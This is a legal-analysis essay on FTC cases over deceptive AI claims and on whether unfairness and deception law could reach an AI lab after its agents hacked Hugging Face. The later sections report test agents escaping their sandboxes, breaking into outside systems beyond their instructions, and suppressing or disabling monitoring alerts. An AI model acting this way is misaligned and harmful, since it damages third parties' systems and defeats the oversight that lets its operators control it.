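The October lawsuits also cover the AI agents that hacked other companies, which one state called "cyberhacking agents". The states argue that the harm to teenagers and the harm from these agents were foreseeable, and that OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They present both kinds of harm as evidence of the same deception. This argument may be easier to make for the chatbot than for the agents, because a court might ask how the break-ins relate to the product consumers used. OpenAI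 said it was still reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

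## The cases against deceptive AI marketing

The states' claim that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing is an accusation of false advertising. The FTC has made similar accusations against many smaller companies that sell AI products, though apparently never against a frontier lab. On 25 September 2024, it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. "Using AI tools to trick, mislead, or defraud people is illegal," said Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, according to Nextgov's *FTC takes action against 5 AI companies under new initiative* (2024).

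In four of the five cases, the FTC accused a company of lying about what it was selling. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) points out that those four clearly fit the agency's enforcement tradition. The fifth company, Rytr, sold a writing tool that other people could use to deceive, and the FTC later withdrew its order against the company.

| Company | What the FTC objected to | Legal grounds | Money | Outcome |
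|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Claim that its "robot lawyer" worked like a human lawyer | Deception | $193,000 | Consent order, January 2025 |
| Rytr | A tool that wrote detailed reviews from a few words | Supplying the means to deceive; unfairness | None | Consent order, December 2024; set aside a year later |
| Ascend Ecom | Claim that AI tools would earn buyers thousands of dollars a month | Section 5, Business Opportunity Rule, Consumer Review Fairness Act | $25 million judgment, partly suspended | Court order and permanent ban, 2025 |
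| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Promise of an "AI-powered Ecommerce Empire" earning $10,000 a month | The same three | $9.8 million judgment, partly suspended | Court order and permanent ban, 2025 |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops run with AI software | Deceptive income claims; contract terms that the Consumer Review Fairness Act forbids | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended | Settlement with a permanent ban, 2025 |

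### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service for consumer problems and legal disputes, at one point for $36 every two months. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and told customers they could sue anyone at the press of a button. It offered "ironclad" letters demanding payment for a broken contract, and prenuptial and custody agreements tailored to the customer. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as calling the robot lawyer "astonishingly similar" to a human one. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a website where the newspaper lets young people post their work.

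The product did much less than a lawyer would. If a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident, then asked for any other questions or concerns. It gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings no matter what the customer typed. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the customer's phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly.

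The FTC put most weight on DoNotPay's lack of evidence. The company had never tested whether the service performed like a lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of the documents that most of the legal features produced, and it had not hired or retained any lawyers to check them. It had built the service from a language-processing model, chatbot software and a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, none of which had been trained on a complete and current collection of US laws and court decisions.

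In the first of two counts, the FTC alleged that the lawyer claims were false or misleading, or that DoNotPay could not substantiate them when it made them. The second alternative is much easier to prove, because an advertiser needs evidence before it makes a claim. The FTC did not have to test the chatbot against human lawyers, and DoNotPay could not have defended itself by testing the product afterwards and finding that it worked.

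The second count against DoNotPay covered claims the FTC called false. The company said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. It also advertised features that subscribers could not get at the time, such as a customised residential lease.

California's state bar started investigating DoNotPay in 2021. In January 2022 the company's chief executive promised the bar that DoNotPay would stop calling its service "the world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC found the phrase in app stores and on TikTok in the second half of 2023. Given that promise, it is hard to believe that the company's continued use of the phrase was an innocent mistake.

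The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 14 January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, roughly the price of 900 one-year subscriptions. The company also had to notify people who had subscribed from 2021 to 2023 of the settlement by email. The order lasts 20 years and covers any online product that the company claims provides professional services, including accounting, medical and computer services.

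DoNotPay may not say that such a product works like a lawyer, or performs as well as another professional, without "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have gathered and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. For five years after a claim last appears, the company must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on it.

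Under the order, DoNotPay can still sell legal help and does not have to improve the product. It could advertise a robot lawyer again if it had good enough evidence for the claim.

Commissioners from both parties supported the case. Khan, a Democrat, joined the Republican Holyoak's *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, the future chairman, wrote that he was "happy to vote for this complaint". He thought customers had probably lost more than their subscription fees, because they may have relied on bad contracts and ineffective court filings. But he insisted that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as any other business, and that Congress had not given it power to regulate AI as such.

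### Three sellers of online shops

Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine all sold people online shops that were supposed to earn money with little work. The FTC said Ascend charged tens of thousands of dollars to open shops through major online retailers and claimed its "cutting edge" AI tools would quickly bring in thousands of dollars a month. Ascend also allegedly failed to honour a "guaranteed buyback", as Akin's *FTC Announces Five Cases Involving Deceptive AI Practices* notes, and tried to stop unhappy customers from posting reviews. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged nearly $2,000 for training and up to $35,000 for a ready-made shop. The FTC alleged that the promised profits never came and that many customers lost significant sums. FBA Machine allegedly took more than $15 million from its customers.

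AI was mostly a sales pitch in these cases. The alleged fraud would have been the same if the sellers had written "automated" instead of "AI-powered". The FTC's announcement of the Ecommerce Empire Builders settlement does not mention AI. The agency says it sued FBA Machine in June 2024, three months before it made the case part of Operation AI Comply. The number of cases in that initiative therefore somewhat overstates how much of the FTC's work concerned AI itself.

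The settlements did address AI claims, however. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) bars Ecommerce Empire Builders from falsely claiming that it will use AI to make a product more profitable. According to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025), Ascend accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities or coaching, which a court approved in August 2025.

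The large judgments depended on the Business Opportunity Rule, which restricts what sellers of business opportunities can say about earnings. Because that rule applied, the FTC could go straight to court for refunds under Section 19. DoNotPay had broken no such rule, so the FTC negotiated a $193,000 payment from the company. The FTC has no rule on AI safety claims, so it would probably have to negotiate with a frontier lab too.

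The three judgments total about $50 million, but the sellers could not pay the full amounts. The settlements suspended part of each judgment in exchange for the sellers' assets. The owner of Ecommerce Empire Builders, for instance, gave up a rental property and four Rolex watches. Any seller who lied about their finances will owe the rest.

### Rytr and the reviews other people might post

Rytr's AI writing assistant had 43 functions, for emails, blog posts, story plots and so on. The FTC objected to one, "Testimonial & Review", which wrote a finished review after a user typed a few words and chose a tone. In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had mentioned neither detail, so anyone who posted the text unedited would almost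 certainly have been inventing an experience.

The FTC also cited Rytr's records of how people used the tool. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another produced over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive other people, not that it had deceived the customers themselves. Under this theory, a supplier can be responsible when someone else uses its product to deceive. In a second count, the FTC alleged unfairness. Fake reviews lead shoppers to waste money, shoppers cannot tell them from real ones, and in the FTC's view the tool had little or no legitimate use.

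Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* calls the first count unusual. The FTC normally pairs such a count with an allegation that someone actually deceived consumers, but here it did not allege that any user had posted a fake review.

Rytr agreed to stop offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. The FTC defended the settlement in a reply to a public comment. It argued that the tool was designed to produce thousands of convincing reviews from almost no input, and that none would reflect a real customer's experience.

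### Ferguson's dissent and the end of the Rytr order

Ferguson and Holyoak voted against the case against Rytr on the same day they supported the one against DoNotPay. In a dissent, Ferguson traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court decision about a company that falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The shops that bought the clothes knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible.

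Ferguson argued that the FTC had traditionally used the theory in two situations. In one, the product was deceptive in itself or had no use except breaking the law, like the boards some companies made for illegal lotteries. In the other, the supplier wrote misleading sales material that someone else passed on to consumers, as the organisers of pyramid schemes do. Rytr had done neither, and an honest customer could use its tool to draft a real review and then correct the details.

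Ferguson wrote that, under the majority's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would also be breaking the law. He compared the case to a 1984 Supreme Court decision about Sony's video recorders. People could use them to copy television programmes illegally, but the Court refused to hold Sony liable because the recorders also had substantial lawful uses.

Ferguson accepted that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark, knew that the licensee was using it to deceive people, and did nothing. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any such deception, nor had it identified any published review generated by Rytr.

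He also called the FTC's move into AI regulation "premature" because nobody yet understood the technology's potential, and he thought that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write threatened free speech under the First Amendment. In the dissent on the unfairness count, Holyoak warned that developers would learn from the case that "an otherwise neutral product used inappropriately can lead to liability", according to Insurance Journal (2024).

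The dissenters had a strong point about the missing evidence, since a case about fake reviews should identify at least one. Rytr's usage records are harder to dismiss. They showed someone generating 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month, and there are few honest reasons to do that. The case might have passed Ferguson's own test if the FTC had found that Rytr's staff noticed this and carried on, but the FTC did not allege that they did.

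The Democratic majority made the order final on 16 December 2024, again over both dissents. The FTC set it aside on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). This was the agency's first action under the instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to review old orders, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* notes. By then the only commissioners were Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Rytr agreed to the change, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the order.

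The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the two dissents, arguing that the complaint described no violation and that the 2024 order therefore only burdened innovation. On the deception count, the FTC found that Rytr's tool was not inherently deceptive, that the company had not written deceptive marketing material, and that nobody had alleged it knew of illegal use. On unfairness, the FTC found no adequate allegation of likely injury and no serious weighing of the tool's benefits.

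The FTC cited no new facts about Rytr when it reversed the order. Ferguson had made most of the legal argument ten months before the White House published its plan, so the plan probably affected the timing of the reversal more than his reasons for it. In that decision, the FTC also said it would keep holding companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their AI can do, and it cited DoNotPay as an example.

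### A weapons scanner, an AI detector and newer cases

In November 2024, two months after the five cases, the FTC sued Evolv Technologies over its advertising for the walk-through security scanners it makes for places such as schools and stadiums. Evolv had claimed that AI enabled the scanners to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings, and more accurately than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student, and had set off alarms over items such as laptops and water bottles.

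Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying any money. It agreed not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners detect and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The company said the FTC had questioned its past marketing, not the basic effectiveness of its technology.

Of all these cases, Evolv's is probably the closest to one about a frontier lab's safety promises. Schools and other organisations bought its scanners, but the people most at risk from a bad scanner are the students who walk through it. The case shows that the FTC does not limit deception cases to products for individual shoppers. Even so, the FTC treated the problem as false advertising and set no minimum standard for how many weapons a scanner must catch. Ferguson supported this approach. The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists Evolv among the cases in which he argued that the FTC should hold companies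 accountable for deceptive claims but should not stretch the law to regulate AI.

The FTC continued to bring such cases after Ferguson became chairman. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing, little better than chance. Workado had also advertised it for many kinds of text, but the FTC alleged that the model's developers had trained or refined it only on academic writing. The order, which became final that August, required Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims and to notify customers, but not to pay anything.

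The FTC also pursued the operators of Click Profit, who sold online shops much like Ascend's and allegedly threatened customers to suppress truthful negative reviews. Their settlements include judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million against two groups of defendants, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bans Click Profit Operators From E-Commerce Industry*. The FTC announced that the operators may no longer sell business opportunities or make false claims about their use of AI.

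In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which advertised its conversational software as a replacement for human customer service staff. Some business owners allegedly lost as much as $250,000. The FTC (2025) accused the company of making false claims about performance and earnings and of refusing refunds it had guaranteed, in violation of the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Business Opportunity Rule. The agency later asked a court to approve a settlement that would ban Air AI from marketing business opportunities, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities*.

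Air AI's software is the closest thing to an AI agent in these cases, because the company sold it to do an employee's work. But the alleged victims were customers who had paid for a product that did not work as promised. The FTC did not allege that the software harmed anyone else.

### How much a settlement proves

None of these companies defended itself at a full trial, so no judge weighed DoNotPay's evidence against the FTC's. In an email it had to send its customers, DoNotPay said it "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, and Ascend and Ecommerce Empire Builders signed similar statements. The complaint against DoNotPay may well be accurate, especially where it quotes the company's own advertisements, but its claim that DoNotPay tested almost nothing is harder for outsiders to check.

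In other cases, judges temporarily halted FBA Machine and Click Profit and put receivers in charge of them, which suggests the FTC had presented serious evidence. But judges make such decisions before both sides have presented all their evidence, and the settlements ended the cases before anyone could test the allegations further.

A settlement can show what a company was willing to give up, but it is weak evidence that the FTC would have won. Rytr, the best example, accepted an order based on a complaint that the FTC later called legally inadequate. The company had earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023, and the order took away only one of its 43 functions. Giving up that function was probably far cheaper than a long lawsuit, whether or not Rytr had broken the law.

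The reversal has the same weakness, since two commissioners rejected a theory that three others had accepted and no court decided who was right. A future majority could revive the theory, perhaps with a stronger complaint. OpenAI and Anthropic could also afford to fight a case that a company like Rytr could not, so a complaint against either might produce a ruling on how Section 5 applies to claims about AI.

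### Testing a frontier lab's safety promises

The FTC reportedly requested marketing materials from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Staff could use them to test a lab's safety promises much as they tested DoNotPay's claims, including whether the lab had evidence for those promises when it made them.

Suppose a lab told customers that it had thoroughly tested its AI agents and that they stay within the limits a user sets. FTC staff could ask for every relevant test the lab ran before making the claim. If the lab had tested the agents only on simple office tasks, the FTC could call the claim unsubstantiated, even if no customer had been harmed. If the lab had logs of agents repeatedly ignoring users' limits, the FTC could call the claim false. The warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach could be important evidence in such a case, but only if OpenAI made a relevant claim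 after receiving them.

A case against a lab would still be harder to make than the one against DoNotPay. DoNotPay had barely tested its product, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs extensively and publish many of the failures. That makes it harder to accuse them of hiding failures, although a warning in a long technical report might not correct a misleading advertisement.

The wording of the promise would also matter. Workado claimed 98% accuracy, which anyone with a set of sample texts could check. A lab that says it "takes safety seriously" has promised almost nothing that a test could disprove. The FTC would have a stronger case against a specific claim, such as that an agent always asks before it deletes a file.

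The promise must also matter to customers' choices. Most of the known break-ins happened during testing, training or internal research, and someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how well a lab contains its unreleased models. A business that plans to give an agent access to its computer systems probably would care. The Evolv and Air AI cases suggest the FTC would be willing to protect that kind of customer.

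Safety claims about AI agents are also harder to verify than the claims in the earlier cases. Lawyers can judge whether a demand letter is competent, and a school can count the knives that a scanner misses, but researchers have no comparably settled way to show that an agent is safe. At both labs, agents escaped the test environments that were supposed to contain them. If the FTC required a lab to use only tests that its field accepts as accurate, as it did with DoNotPay, the lab might be unable to make any broad safety claim for years.

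The request for marketing materials is poor evidence that the FTC has turned to the safety of AI agents. Commissioners of both parties have supported cases about false AI claims since 2024, long before the first break-in by a lab's agents became public. An order like DoNotPay's would also do little by itself to make agents safer, because a lab could comply by withdrawing the marketing claim without changing its agents.

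## Whether consumer protection law reaches harm done by AI agents

To make a lab change how it tests or contains its agents, the FTC would probably have to allege that the lab's carelessness was itself unfair. It does not appear to have published such a complaint about an AI agent, but it has brought comparable cases over weak data security and badly run facial recognition.

Criminal law might seem a more natural fit for a break-in than consumer protection law. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation and allows some civil lawsuits. Alston & Bird (2026) told clients that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would commit a crime. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, asked whether a company could be liable when an AI agent does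 the same.

Intent would be hard to prove. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant to gain access and knew the facts that made it unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not consider such a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thought the lack-of-intent defence would weaken over time, because a company that has already seen its agents hack someone can hardly say it did not know they could.

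State AI law also had a gap, since California's new law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The FTC can enforce Section 5 without proving intent or relying on a specific AI statute, and some of the people Johnson interviewed suggested that it treat hacks by agents as unfair or deceptive practices.

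### Wyndham, LabMD and Rite Aid

In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the computers of the hotel company Wyndham three times. The FTC alleged that they took the payment card details of more than 619,000 consumers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. It accused Wyndham of storing card numbers in readable text and allowing easily guessed passwords. It also said that after the first attack, Wyndham did not monitor its network for the hackers' malware, which they then used again.

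Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness claim, but the Third Circuit ruled against it in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). The company argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself the victim of a crime. The judges disagreed, because a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else causes it more directly. They also held that unfair conduct need not be unscrupulous, and that a practice can be unfair before it has injured anyone.

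Wyndham also objected that the FTC had never told it which security measures the law required. The court replied that the statute itself gave enough notice. A legal commentary, *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), quotes the court's description of the test as a "cost-benefit analysis", which compares the likely harm to consumers with the cost of stronger security. Wyndham could hardly claim it lacked notice after the second and third attacks. The FTC had also published a security guidebook and brought similar complaints against other companies.

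After this ruling, a lab would have trouble arguing that it is not responsible because its agents acted on their own. OpenAI was also more directly involved in the Hugging Face attack than Wyndham was in the hacking of its systems, since it built the agents and was running them. A lab would have a better argument that it lacked notice, because the FTC appears to have published no guidebook on containing AI agents. It could say it had no warning before the first break-out, but not after repeated ones.

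The ruling decided only that the FTC could sue. The judges assumed the allegations were true, and Wyndham settled in December 2015 before any court decided whether its security was unfair.

The FTC did less well against LabMD, a small medical testing company. LabMD's billing manager had unwittingly shared confidential patient files containing names, dates of birth and social security numbers, according to The WBK Firm's *Eleventh Circuit Invalidates FTC Cease and Desist Order Requiring “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Measures*. An administrative law judge dismissed the FTC's complaint because the agency had not proved that consumers had suffered substantial injury. According to Midpage's *LabMD v. FTC*, the commissioners overruled the judge and ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal data.

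LabMD appealed, and the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was unfair. But the order demanded an overhaul rather than an end to any particular practice, and the overhaul had to meet what the court considered an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to Justia's summary, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). If the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying the order, a judge would have had no clear way to tell whether it had.

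An order requiring a lab to run a "reasonable" agent safety programme would have the same defect. The Eleventh Circuit, which ruled for LabMD, covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore probably appeal there.

The case of Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, is closer to AI. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed innocent shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had used poor-quality photographs and had not tracked its errors.

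Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the photographs and any algorithms built from them. It would have to test any similar system it used afterwards, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks.

The Rite Aid settlement is probably the closest the FTC has come to calling the careless operation of an AI system unfair regardless of what the company advertised. The injured shoppers had not chosen the system, and many did not know about it. The FTC also counted humiliation and false accusation as injuries, not just lost money. But no court reviewed the theory, and the three commissioners who voted for the settlement were all Democrats who have since left. A lab could also point out that Rite Aid deliberately used its system on the people it harmed, whereas OpenAI did not intend its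 agents to interact with the public at all.

### The Hugging Face breach under the unfairness test

The FTC has not published a complaint over the breach, so how the unfairness test would apply to it is a matter of analysis.

The FTC would have to show substantial injury, and its case looks weakest on this point. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and hire investigators, which accounts for most of the known damage. The company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There are no reports of anything like the card fraud at Wyndham.

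The FTC could add up smaller losses across many users. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, and the FTC counted consumers' lost time as an injury in the Wyndham case. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. In a hypothetical case where 200,000 users each spent ten minutes replacing a token, they would lose more than 33,000 hours in total. A court might still see the chore as a nuisance rather than an injury.

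A better argument would rely on the words "likely to cause". In California's account, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI did not realise they were its own until later. A lab that can lose track of so many agents capable of hacking is taking a serious risk with other people's data, even if the agents are only trying to get the answers to a test. It is uncertain how far the FTC can take this argument, because the LabMD court did not decide whether weak security is unfair when it causes no tangible injury (Thomas, 2018, *The Eleventh Circuit Avoids Opining on the FTC’s Authority*; Sullivan & Cromwell, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cease and Desist Order*).

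The injury must also fall on consumers, and Hugging Face is a company. The FTC's 1964 test for unfairness counted harm to "consumers (or competitors or other businessmen)", but Congress's 1994 definition mentions only consumers. The FTC does protect small businesses when they buy something, as in the Air AI case. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this episode, so the FTC would do better to rely on harm to Hugging Face's users, many of whom are individual programmers and researchers.

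The statute refers to "consumers", not "customers", which would count against OpenAI if it replied that those users were not its customers either. The FTC has already won a case in which many of the victims had never dealt with the company. Neovi ran a website that let people create cheques without proving that the bank account was theirs, and fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a ruling that Neovi had acted unfairly. Neovi had kept delivering unverified cheques after many people complained.

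It would be easy to show that users could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because they could not have known that OpenAI was running a hacking test, let alone stopped it. OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face should have secured its servers better, but the statute concerns what consumers could have avoided, not what another company could have. The agents also got in through a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

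How large the benefits appear would depend on how the FTC described the practice. If the practice is testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, the benefits are large, because a lab that skips such tests may release a dangerous model without knowing it. If the practice is running those tests with weakened safeguards, in a poorly isolated environment and without enough monitoring, the only benefits are the time and money saved. The FTC would naturally choose the second, narrower description.

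OpenAI has since promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, Xinhua reported. The FTC could cite these changes as precautions OpenAI could have taken earlier. Federal evidence rules generally forbid using later fixes to prove fault, but they allow such evidence to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. OpenAI could answer that sealing the environment makes some tests less realistic, which is a fair objection to limiting internet access but not to monitoring.

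The FTC would have a reasonable case on everything except injury. It could strengthen its injury argument by treating the breach as one example of a pattern that also includes the ChatGPT images and the other websites OpenAI's agents reached. It could even include the Australian Medicare portal, because Section 5 covers some harm abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. But most of those incidents seem to have caused little damage either, so the FTC might still have to persuade a judge to act on the risk of a worse one.

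### A safety promise under the deception test

The FTC would not have to prove injury if it alleged deception. A good example of a promise that might be deceptive appears in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026. California says OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in "sandboxes", isolated environments strong enough to keep them from doing damage outside. That is the state's paraphrase, and a court would look closely at OpenAI's exact words.

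The FTC would have to show that OpenAI's assurance was likely to mislead. It could call the assurance false if OpenAI repeated it while agents were already escaping. If OpenAI gave the assurance before the escapes began, the FTC could ask what evidence the company had that the environment would contain the agents.

OpenAI might reply that it promised to take precautions, not that they would always work. Wyndham's privacy policy contained a similar caveat, that "guaranteed security" does not exist. The FTC charged the company with deception anyway, because the policy also described encryption and firewalls that Wyndham allegedly did not use. A caveat therefore would not protect a lab that described safeguards it did not have, but it might protect one whose safeguards failed, unless the lab already knew they were failing.

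The promise must also matter to customers. The FTC presumes that an explicit promise does, since a company would have little reason to make one that didn't. A lab could try to rebut this presumption if the promise appeared deep in a technical report that few customers read.

Omissions are harder to treat as deceptive. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Failing to disclose incidents is not deceptive in itself, but it becomes deceptive when it makes something the company did say misleading, for example if OpenAI presented the 27 incidents as a complete list. The two totals may also reflect different definitions of an incident.

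The FTC could bring the same kind of case over promises that labs have made since the breach. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that it could enforce the voluntary commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House on 29 September. OpenAI would have less excuse for breaking a promise made after that date, because by then it knew how its agents had escaped. According to Boone, the company also reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have to take account of that finding in any later claim that its monitoring is reliable.

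On the known facts, a deception charge over a specific safety claim looks easier to win than an unfairness charge. The FTC could still bring both, as it did against Wyndham. The court in that case noted that the same facts often support both charges.

### Internal tests and nonprofit testers

Testing an unreleased model probably meets Section 5's commerce requirement, though a lab might object that it is research. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and Congress added "or affecting" in 1975 to extend the law beyond transactions. OpenAI tests models as part of developing products for sale, and its agents disrupted a company with customers across the country.

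A more serious version of the objection is that a laboratory accident is not a business "practice", so the FTC should leave it to the victim to sue. A single escape might look like an accident, but more than 80 losses of control, together with warnings that the company missed, look more like the way OpenAI ran its tests. The statute also covers unfair "acts", so even a single event is not automatically exempt.

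The FTC's power over nonprofit organisations is more limited, because it can sue a corporation only if the corporation works for its own profit or that of its members. A nonprofit can still meet this test. In 1999 the Supreme Court let the FTC proceed against the California Dental Association, a nonprofit, because the association gave its dentist members substantial economic benefits, such as insurance, marketing and lobbying.

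METR is probably outside Section 5, unless its finances show something unexpected. It does not look much like the dental association, because the labs whose models it examines are not its members and it has published criticism of them. The FTC could argue that METR's assessments help the labs sell their products, but that alone would probably not make METR a business run for the labs' profit.

METR would still have to answer a civil investigative demand, which the FTC can send to organisations it cannot sue. METR could ask the commissioners to narrow a demand that was too broad or too expensive to answer, but it could not refuse one just because it is a charity.

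OpenAI's unusual structure would not protect it much either. California sued both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose, and the FTC can sue it like any other business. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation.

### Ferguson on who is responsible

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable for any harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks, BNN Bloomberg reported. He objected to talking about agents as if they were people, which he thought helped companies escape blame. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) also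 reported that Ferguson held human operators accountable rather than their tools.

No customer was to blame for the Hugging Face breach, so Ferguson can hold OpenAI responsible for its own tests without contradicting his Rytr dissent, which concerned misuse by a company's customers.

The comparison with a tool is less convincing. In Ferguson's example, the tool follows its user's instructions, but OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked for. The example therefore doesn't settle the hard legal question of whether a company is responsible when its tool goes beyond its instructions. The Wyndham ruling offers a better answer because the court considered whether the harm was foreseeable.

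Ferguson's reasoning could also shift liability away from the labs. If the person who instructs an agent is responsible, a business whose purchased agent hacks a competitor might be liable instead of the lab that made the agent. Zweifel-Keegan similarly warns businesses that they will need detailed records of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. A comment at a public event binds neither the courts nor the other commissioner, so Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" does not create a national standard in practice, although Zweifel-Keegan thinks it does. The remark is still good evidence that the chairman would not accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse.

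### The lawsuits over the breach

While the FTC gathers documents, others have already taken OpenAI to court.

| Who sued | When | Main legal grounds | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit | 29 September 2026 | California's computer crime law | An order to prevent further hacks |
| Florida | 1 June 2026; injunction request in late September | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | No new models without independent guardrails; no minors on ChatGPT; civil penalties |
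| California | 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition law, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices; penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |

LASST argues that OpenAI knowingly "caused" the unauthorised access to Hugging Face's computers. The group alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

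The California law rules out one defense, but LASST must still prove the rest of its case. A developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The law also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face, not LASST. OpenAI will therefore probably contest the group's right to sue before any judge considers who is responsible for the agents. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) and *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reported the filing, but it is unclear how far the case has progressed since.

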